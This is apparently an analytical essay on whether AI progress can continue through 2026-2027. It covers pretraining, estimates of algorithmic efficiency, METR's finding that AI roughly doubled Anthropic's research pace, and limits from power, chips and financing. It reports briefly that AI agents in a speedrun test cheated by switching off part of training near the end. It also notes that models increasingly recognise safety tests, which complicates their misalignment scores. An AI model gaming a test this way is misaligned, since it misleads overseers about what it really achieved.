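Pretraining brought worthwhile gains again in 2026, contrary to the claim that it had stopped doing so. That claim had seemed to hold for nearly three years at OpenAI, where a better base model contributed little to progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Losses also fell faster in 2026, whereas they should have fallen more slowly if a shortage of text had begun to limit training. The stricter claim, that losses are now higher than the scaling law predicts, cannot be tested without compute figures for each model.

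Ord was right that companies would return to pretraining. His "bit of slowdown" in 2026 is barely compatible with the public index up to June, and the later losses and METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against it. It is too early to test his prediction of a clearer slowdown from 2027. His argument about cost depends on how much compute the new gains took, and Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP is some evidence against it.

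Hooker's doubts about compute fitted 2025 well, when GPT-4.5 lost to models with a weaker base but better post-training. The evidence from 2026 supports them less. Mythos was clearly better than its predecessors and probably much larger, though Anthropic may also have improved its methods. Safety tests reported by IT之家 avoid some of that problem by comparing models within one generation. Anthropic's automated score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models get larger. Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

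Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026, and so far he has been right, at least by strict definitions such as Hassabis's. Marcus's claim about reliability is harder to judge because the most impressive results come from fields where a program or an expert can check the answer.

Sutskever's claim that models generalise badly has the same difficulty. A model that proves a theorem nobody had proved before is not repeating its training data, which counts against the strongest version of his argument. But mathematics is among the subjects on which companies train models most heavily. WeirdML is closer to what he had in mind because few companies train for its conditions. Models have improved on it steadily, but the rate of improvement has not increased.

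## Whether better algorithms and AI-assisted research can replace more compute

If developers can keep finding ways to train better models on the same chips, shortages of electricity or money matter less. How much less depends on how fast methods improve, and on whether they would keep improving without ever-larger computers. Estimates of the yearly improvement range from threefold to about 60-fold, mostly because they measure different things.

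### Three times a year or sixty

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho found that algorithmic efficiency had risen about threefold a year. The study used models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pretraining, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

The sixfold estimate that accompanied the ECI comes from a simple equation:

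**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Like Whitfill and colleagues, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within a family, using three generations of Meta's Llama. The average *k* was 0.168. With *k* fixed at that value, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

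The estimate is very sensitive to *k*, because if extra compute adds less capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. Using the first Llama generation alone gives a gain of 5× a year, while Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1× to 50× a year. When they looked at the models that used compute most efficiently, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×.

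MIRI's analysis takes a fixed level of capability, finds the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute, and draws a line through them. It then repeats this for other levels. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold each year. An average of the lines, weighted by judgement, gives about 60-fold. The forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

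These larger figures measure how quickly others can catch up. Suppose a leading developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model. A year later, with methods six times as efficient, it could build an equally good one with 10^24. A smaller rival might need only 3 × 10^23, a twentieth of the original, because it can also train on answers from the leader's model and copy a training recipe that already works. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so its next run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would match a run of about 3.6 × 10^25 with the old methods, not the 1.2 × 10^26 that the rival's 20-fold saving might suggest.

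Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which methods they include. MIRI includes post-training, so it would credit algorithms with most of the gain from GPT-4o to o1. An estimate based on pretraining alone would miss that gain. Neither MIRI nor Ho and colleagues count the extra compute that a reasoning model needs for each answer, so some of the compute that appears to be saved has moved from training to use.

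| Estimate | What it compares | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | Pretraining compute for the same performance, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | About 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models that use compute best | About 9 times (3 to 40) |
| MIRI, median | Least compute to reach a given capability, 2023 to 2025 | 16 times |
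| MIRI, weighted average | The same | About 60 times |

The sixfold estimate is the most useful for judging limits on the frontier, despite its very wide range. On the paper's original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have improved them by about 0.3. If training compute stopped growing and methods kept improving as before, progress would continue at a little over half its previous speed.

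### Gains that depend on scale

Methods might not keep improving as before, though. Ho and colleagues assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, but they lacked the data to test this.

Earlier work credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain. They measured the effect of important innovations in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, assessed from published results, added less than another tenfold. Most of the gain remained unexplained.

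They found much of the missing gain in the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. A transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage over an LSTM is modest at small scale but becomes very large in big models. When they extrapolated that effect to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch.

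A small improvement in the scaling exponent can save a lot of compute at large scale. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.05 and a new one has 0.06. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^1.2, so the factor saved grows as C^0.2. If the new method cuts compute by a factor of 2 in a small experiment, it cuts compute by a factor of 20 in a run 100,000 times larger.

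This makes algorithms and compute complements, so each is more useful when a developer has more of the other. A developer limited to small models would have gained much less from the past decade's ideas. If training runs stopped growing, some of the measured algorithmic progress would probably stop too, so the estimate of "a little over half speed" may be too high. Good ideas would also be harder to recognise, because a small experiment can miss a method whose benefits appear only in large models.

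The NanoGPT speedrun is some evidence that algorithms can improve without large-scale computing, since its volunteers made a small model train 33 times faster in a little over two years, or roughly fivefold a year. Some of that speedup came from using the chips better, which reduces the time without reducing the number of calculations. Gundlach and colleagues also found that many innovations other than the transformer depend little on scale. Their overall finding that algorithmic gains depend on scale therefore relies heavily on one exceptional invention, and the next important idea may not behave the same way.

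### Anthropic's smaller training runs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Some had used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Before the disclosure, outsiders could only guess how much compute went into the newest models.

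That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and less than a tenth of the level the trend in the largest training runs had reached by November 2026. Ordinary algorithmic progress could explain part of the gap. If algorithms became six times as efficient in a year, 10^26 FLOP would achieve as much as 6 × 10^26 FLOP with the older methods, which is slightly more than Grok 4 used. A model that clearly beat Grok 4 with much less than 10^26 FLOP would require faster progress, or a developer that was already more efficient than xAI.

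McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he acknowledges he cannot see their figures. He says much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. He also says AI could speed up progress as it does more of the research, even without much larger training runs. Anthropic had already recommended in June that regulators lower their compute threshold for models from large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

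Of the two co-founders, McCandlish calls compute an important foundation for AI development, and Kaplan thinks it may still be the most important resource for AI research. The disclosed figures cover the training of individual models, and a company may use far more compute on experiments beforehand. "Most" is also consistent with Anthropic's largest models having passed 10^26.

The disclosure still weakens the case for forecasts that measure progress by the size of the largest training run, because Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs that many developers could afford.

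### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR assessed whether AI itself was speeding up this work at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

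The team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It placed them on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most employees could first use each one. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, three of these models finished training between July and October.

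METR measured progress with AECI and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the past year's gains would have taken about two years.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the way the index treats difficult tasks. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The team disagreed, although most members settled on a doubling.

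False alarms are also a known problem with this kind of index. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress to test whether they could detect a sudden acceleration. Their method detected a real doubling within two to three months, but on average it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. METR had a full year of results and much other evidence, so that error rate does not apply directly, but it is a good reason not to rely on the benchmark trend alone.

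### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Training compute could still have contributed by growing at its usual rate. The public finding also doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments as a cause.

METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose 1.9-fold, as estimated, AI alone would have raised it about 1.7-fold (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and the company's staff did not agree on AI's share.

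Most of the benefit came from people using AI as an assistant. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff saw early signs that it soon might.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these estimates little weight because staff voted by clicking an emoji and because individual productivity is different from company-wide progress.

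METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more information.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including details of possible bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress that would help answer whether better methods can replace compute. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than it should have to.

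In August, Anthropic publicly said AI was accelerating its research, but not yet twofold. This statement left out the central estimate in its private report, which was just below two, and the company's view that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in that report implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

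### From a doubling to superintelligence

The result surprised METR's team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Zvi. The surprise is reasonable because, unless compute grows faster, doubling the pace of progress takes much more than double the research work.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much larger. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Like Whitfill and colleagues, she multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency, and she calls the product effective compute.

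If training compute and efficiency each supplied half of the earlier growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve three times as fast as before to double the total growth rate. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better methods, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. Labour then has to rise fourfold to double the pace and ninefold to triple it. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour would have to rise tenfold today, as if Anthropic's researchers had ten working days for every day that passed outside the company.

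The tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold gain that employees reported, but this is weak confirmation because METR itself distrusts the polls and Cotra's answer depends heavily on the importance of labour. A rise of about 3 to 5 times would be enough at the start if labour counts for two-thirds of the input, as the earlier estimates for OpenAI suggest, but researchers would need a rise of 8 to 27 times if it counts for only a third.

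Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the research that produces still better models. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it does depend on the strong assumption that each new generation speeds up research by more than the next generation becomes harder to build. One apparent doubling at one company is not enough evidence to establish that assumption.

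The 2024 acceleration on the ECI was similar in size to Anthropic's and happened without AI doing much of the research. Progress did not keep accelerating afterward. Anthropic's acceleration may be different because METR attributes most of it to AI, but much of the evidence for that attribution is secret.

The case is also weaker outside Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Under Cotra's simplest assumptions, a 1.4-fold acceleration requires algorithmic progress to run 1.8 times as fast and labour to increase about threefold. That would still be a large effect, but it would be a much less convincing basis for predicting superintelligence in a year.

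OpenAI gives AI less credit for its own progress in 2026. However, AI did have meaningful input into the design of the company's newest models, and Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He reasons that people have often overlooked simple ideas for years. AI had just answered a series of old mathematics problems, and he expects something similar in deep learning. But testing a new training method may require an expensive training run, whereas a mathematical proof can be checked on an ordinary computer.

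### How well AI does research alone

A direct experiment gave much less impressive results. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people are more cost-effective than an AI agent at improving something. It measures labour, running the agent and the compute for its experiments in dollars, so slow but cheap work can be compared with fast but expensive work.

METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun. Counting people's time at $150 an hour, it estimated that they spend about $2,500 for each further one-percent improvement. Six AI models then worked on the problem alone, starting from a record set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

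The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on careful checking, while GPT-5.5 improved the training speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR valued all the human work on the speedrun at roughly $250,000. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable and praised one as clever, but considered many of the others unoriginal. The agents also cheated several times, for instance by switching off part of the training just before the end.

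This counts against the idea that AI could already run the research by itself in mid-2026, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic's acceleration. METR did not test newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and the agents began with code that experts had already improved dozens of times. Most importantly, the agents worked without people, while most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from researchers working with AI. An agent that cannot choose a promising idea may still save a researcher two days of programming.

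METR suggests measuring the benefit of AI assistance by comparing the same researchers' work with and without it. This experiment would be difficult to organise but would provide better evidence than polls or a benchmark trend. Some of METR's earlier studies found that people did worse with AI than without it, so whether AI helps or hinders researchers also needs testing.

### How much compute better methods could replace

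If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold. If shortages of power or money cut the growth of training compute to twofold, efficiency would have to grow 15-fold a year to keep the same pace. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 1.5 times as fast as before. If training compute stopped growing, efficiency would have to grow 30-fold a year, or about 1.9 times as fast.

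Cotra estimates an increase of 2 to 3 times for Anthropic. At that rate, the company could stop enlarging its training runs and still improve its models at roughly the pace of 2024 and 2025, at least for a while, though it would lose the recent acceleration. Even the lower figure for all developers implies enough algorithmic progress to make up for a fall to twofold growth in compute.

These calculations assume that new methods work as well when model size is fixed as when models keep growing, which Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt. The calculations also leave out the chips that AI researchers need. Anthropic has studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform, according to Infobae. When agents make experiments quicker to set up, researchers want to run more of them, which takes more chips. Better methods can replace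 very large training runs more easily than they can replace compute as a whole.

Algorithmic progress now seems to depend on more than compute, contrary to the assumption behind Whitfill and colleagues' forecast. If METR is right about the cause, AI labour has changed the relationship between compute and progress that held up to 2025. Compute still helps, because a company with more chips can run more agents, test more ideas and discover which of them work at scale. METR tentatively finds no significant bottleneck, but its finding extends only to late 2027, before compute growth slows in many forecasts.

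## Whether electricity, chips and construction can keep up

Developers need data centres to run more agents and experiments. A data centre needs chips, a building, cooling and a steady supply of electricity, and in 2026 the electricity usually took longest to arrange.

### What a large data centre has to wait for

A large data centre typically takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer has permits, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). The bank's researchers think heavy spending could cut this to as little as a year. Shortages of labour and equipment are the most common causes of delay.

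Transformers, which lower the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level buildings can use, take longer to get. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a survey by Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, in which the average wait was 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, and 144 weeks for the largest units. Only a few mills make the special steel, and manufacturers spend months testing each unit.

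Zhou's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages, half planned data centers delayed* gives a more alarming Bloomberg figure for transformer delivery, which took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now take up to five years. Five years is the worst case, and the average in Wood Mackenzie's survey is close to the top of the pre-2020 range. Imports have helped, with purchases of high-power transformers from China rising from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025.

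Connecting to the grid can take longer still. Before a grid operator connects a new power plant or a large customer, it simulates the effect at peak demand and works out which lines and substations need upgrading. This took less than 20 months for the median power plant in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Operators handle requests in the order they arrive and charge almost nothing for them, so developers often submit several for one project. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies for the projects behind it.

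Data centres wait in a separate but similar queue. In October 2025, the data centres seeking to connect to the main Texas grid would have needed 143.5 gigawatts, but the grid had never supplied more than 85.9. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* puts the wait at seven to ten years or more if the grid upgrades include a new high-voltage line.

A developer that arranges its own power plant instead has to wait for turbines. The manufacturer GE Vernova sells places in its production schedule to customers who have not yet decided what they need. It signed agreements for 21 gigawatts of gas equipment in the first quarter of 2026, but only 2 gigawatts were firm orders. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it agreed, in June 2026, to supply a Microsoft data centre in West Texas from a 2.67-gigawatt plant. The plant should start producing power in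 2028, roughly four years after Chevron ordered the turbines.

### Where the electricity goes

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that less than half of an AI data centre's electricity reaches the chips. Cooling takes a large share of the rest. Liquid flowing through metal plates carries heat away from the servers and transfers it to water, which releases it outdoors.

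Grok 4's final training run used only about as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Experiments and abandoned models take much more. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of the compute used for research and development.

Inference probably uses the most computing power across the AI industry. Brookings cites estimates of its share as high as 80% to 90%. The share is likely lower at frontier developers, which run far more experiments than companies that only serve finished models.

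Training needs high, steady power for weeks or months, at one site or several closely connected ones, while companies can spread inference over many smaller sites. A developer short of power can therefore protect an important training run by limiting customers' use or postponing experiments. The shortage would first cause slower service, higher prices and fewer experiments, and only later smaller models.

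### The largest sites of 2026

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts. Next came SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

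Epoch AI estimates many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 40% to the power a site needs. The research firm SemiAnalysis ranks Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus first, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, but each cluster combines several campuses.

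Capacity has grown quickly. Abilene had about 0.3 gigawatts running in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, less than half its November capacity. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

Growth in the largest AI data center's computing capacity may now pause. In June, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projected that no site would have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Growth should then return to its trend as larger sites open. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest under construction, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

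A pause that long need not hold back training. Colossus 2 has computing capacity equal to roughly 1.2 million H100 chips, enough to complete a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. That is three times the current trend for the largest runs, and at least about 30 times the compute used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

### How much planned capacity arrives on time

Goldman Sachs expects electricity demand from US data centres to more than double between 2025 and 2027. The forecast covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

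| Year | New US capacity (gigawatts) | Electricity demand (gigawatts) | Share of US summer peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8.5 | 31 | 4.1% |
| 2026, forecast | 13.6 | 41 | 5.3% |
| 2027, forecast | 36.3 | 66 | 8.5% |

The forecasts already allow for delays. In the past, about 72% of the capacity scheduled for the following year opened on time. Goldman's researchers assume about 60% for the next year and 50% over the next two. Some of the missing capacity was never likely to be built, because developers apply in several regions and build only at the best site. Construction could therefore reach a record even if half of planned capacity does not open on time.

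The 2027 forecast is the doubtful one because it requires new capacity to grow 2.7-fold in a year. According to an online summary of Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Likely to Surge* (2026), the bank's equity analysts, who use a different database, expect demand of only 50 gigawatts in 2027, which would still be about 60% more than in 2025.

The most widely repeated warning came from Sightline Climate, a data firm that tracks large projects around the world. It counted 16 gigawatts of data center capacity due to open in 2026, of which only about 5 were under construction, and expected 30% to 50% not to open by the end of the year (Utility Dive (2026)). According to Latitude Media, a quarter of the projects had not disclosed where their power would come from. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio (2026)) reported an estimate from a firm called Currence,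 but the main figures were identical to Sightline's, so the estimate is not independent confirmation.

SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival database, objects that Sightline badly undercounts construction. SemiAnalysis's satellite images show that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. Sightline's totals do look low, since it counted nearly 6 gigawatts opening worldwide in 2025, while Goldman counted 8.5 in just the United States.

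Even Sightline's figures imply growth. If half of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 arrived late, the other 8 would still open that year. Sightline analyst Olivia Wang said in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) that the year was on track to beat the 2025 record.

Whether electricity supply can keep up depends heavily on location. Texas and Georgia are adding enough power plants to absorb most of the new demand, but Goldman thinks grids in the Mid-Atlantic, the Mid-Continent and the Northwest may have to turn some data centres away.

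### Ways round the grid

Gas turbines beside the data centre are the quickest substitute for a grid connection. When xAI's first Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of turbines. Patrizio reports that projects supplying some or all of their own power make up fewer than 10% of announced sites but nearly half of announced capacity.

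Grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable, so developers often plan to switch to it later. The turbines also need fuel. After New Mexico's regulators blocked a gas pipeline to Project Jupiter, Oracle issued a force majeure notice to protect itself financially against delay or cancellation, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026). Pollution from turbines has added to local opposition.

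Batteries can cover short gaps in power supply. Texas went from almost no grid batteries in 2020 to 8.6 gigawatts by October 2025. But batteries run down after a few hours, so they cannot power a training run through several days of poor sun and wind.

Data centres could also use less power when everyone else needs it most. Grid operators build for a few peak hours a year, and much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, all at peak times, the US grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. A cut of that size is equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Duke University report that likewise found room on the existing grid for very large additions.

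These results depend on data centres cutting their power use exactly when the grid is strained. Interrupting a training run leaves expensive chips idle. Spare capacity nationwide also does not help a site whose local power line is full. Inference is easier to move than training, and the US energy secretary's advisory board suggested sending some of it to regions with spare power. However, eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that the board still saw a need for power that is always available.

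Splitting a training run among several sites lets it draw more power than any one location can supply. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts, less than a frontier training run may need by 2030. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Splitting the run makes power easier to find but doesn't reduce the total needed, and every site still needs transformers and a grid connection.

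### Whether power is the "forever bottleneck"

Jason Tofsky, a senior Goldman Sachs banker, called power "probably the forever bottleneck" in October 2026. *The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 2,600 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage were waiting to connect to the US grid, more than twice the grid's existing capacity. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also treats electricity as the tightest limit on US computing capacity.

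Epoch AI thinks people exaggerate the electricity problem. Ostrovsky expects US electricity supply will probably keep up because power costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can also pay more for power.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical frontier data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* puts the cost of a gas plant at more than $3 billion per gigawatt, up from about $1 billion a decade ago. The plant therefore costs about 7% as much as the data centre, excluding fuel and spare capacity. If the chips last five years, leaving a gigawatt of them idle for one year wastes about $6 billion, or about twice the price of the plant.

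In the short run, when turbine factories are full, paying more mostly moves a buyer up the queue and delays utilities and other industries that want the same equipment. Over several years, higher prices give manufacturers a reason to expand.

Goldman's evidence is also less discouraging than its slogan. It counted 86 US projects that had been cancelled or significantly delayed since January, but linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. Goldman also has a commercial interest in the subject. Tofsky co-wrote *Investing in the Architecture of AI's Future* (Seevers, Tofsky and McConathy, 2026), which encourages investors to look at power, cooling and grid equipment, and Goldman's alternative-investment business manages more than $625 billion (Fortune, 2026).

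Tofsky's description is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, because power could remain the scarcest input for years while its supply keeps growing. The important dispute is over how fast supply can grow.

### Chips and memory

Chips are scarce too, so the Goldman paper's claim that power, grid equipment and cooling account for all the chokepoints is too strong. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in new computing capacity is well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI cannot distinguish a further slowdown from a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips arrive in large numbers.

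Each additional processor also needs advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked to move data quickly. Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* describes how AI companies' demand has diverted production of memory, storage and ordinary processors, making PCs and game consoles more expensive. AI developers have partly solved their shortage of these components by outbidding other buyers.

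Chip output can still rise quickly. Shipments of Google's TPU chips through its partner Broadcom grew by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. The total computing capacity shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Packaging and memory had therefore not capped production, though one company's strong quarter does not show that the shortage is ending.

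Counting calculations also understates what the new chips can do for customers, because running an agent depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI accounted for these factors and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This growth eases a shortage of compute for inference more than one for training.

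Even a company that secures scarce chips years ahead may have nowhere to power them if its data centre is finished late. Almost half of the US data centres in development belong to first-time developers, according to a Bloomberg columnist quoted by The Week, so some delays seem likely.

### What scarcity has done to Chinese developers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers are the closest thing to a test of how AI progresses with less compute. In its report for the 2026 financial year, Nvidia said it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. According to Tom's Hardware, the US allowed some sales of the H200, a powerful older chip, but required buyers to use it inside China, while the Chinese government told companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for operations abroad.

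Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, produces far less computing power than Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, according to Epoch AI. Together these figures imply that Nvidia's total output is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory should shrink to 11 times, but its lead in computing per gigabyte should grow to nine times, leaving its total output about 100 times Huawei's.

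Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows that a country relying on weaker chips needs more electricity and money for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. Its capacity is 7% of Colossus 2's, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. For the same amount of computing, Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power and, at typical US construction costs, was about twice as expensive.

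Chinese companies are still training large models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If true, the claim would show that large training runs on Chinese hardware are possible, but not that the model is good. The software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and Epoch AI expects developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

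The catch-up estimates discussed earlier suggest how long a shortage of compute might delay a developer. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about ten months to match the leader's existing model, or about seven months if the fall is 60-fold. If the developer had no leader to learn from and its methods improved only sixfold a year, the delay would be about 15 months.

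Chinese developers can study American models and have had some access to Nvidia chips, so their experience is better evidence of what it takes to follow the leading models than of what it takes to surpass them. They also have a strong incentive to get more from each chip. The Council on Foreign Relations still considers their limited compute a serious handicap. It calculates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

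### Delay now, slower growth later

These shortages will probably delay new capacity over the next year or two. If only half of the 36 gigawatts that Goldman expects in 2027 opened on time, the missing 18 would equal about six months of construction at the forecast pace. That would be expensive for the companies waiting, but more new capacity would still open in 2027 than in any earlier year.

In the longer term, AI's power capacity cannot keep growing exponentially. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity worldwide at the end of 2025. If that doubled every year, it would reach 960 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or roughly three-quarters of the generating capacity now connected to the US grid. Forecasts from Goldman and Epoch AI are all far lower.

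Goldman expects data centres' global demand for power to rise by 170% between 2025 and 2030, or about 22% a year. If AI's power use grew at that rate and chips kept becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, AI's computing capacity would grow about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold if its power use doubled each year. AI will probably take a growing share of data-centre power, so its computing capacity should grow faster than 1.7-fold. Individual developers can grow faster still by taking a larger share of the world's chips, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing, but only until little of the supply is left for them to gain.

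## Whether the spending can be sustained

In autumn 2026, some of the companies that build data centres began to have trouble borrowing. How much this threatens AI progress depends on which spending they can no longer fund. A laboratory's research compute costs more than ten times as much as a final training run, and the industry's data centres cost more than ten times as much as that research compute.

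### Three different costs

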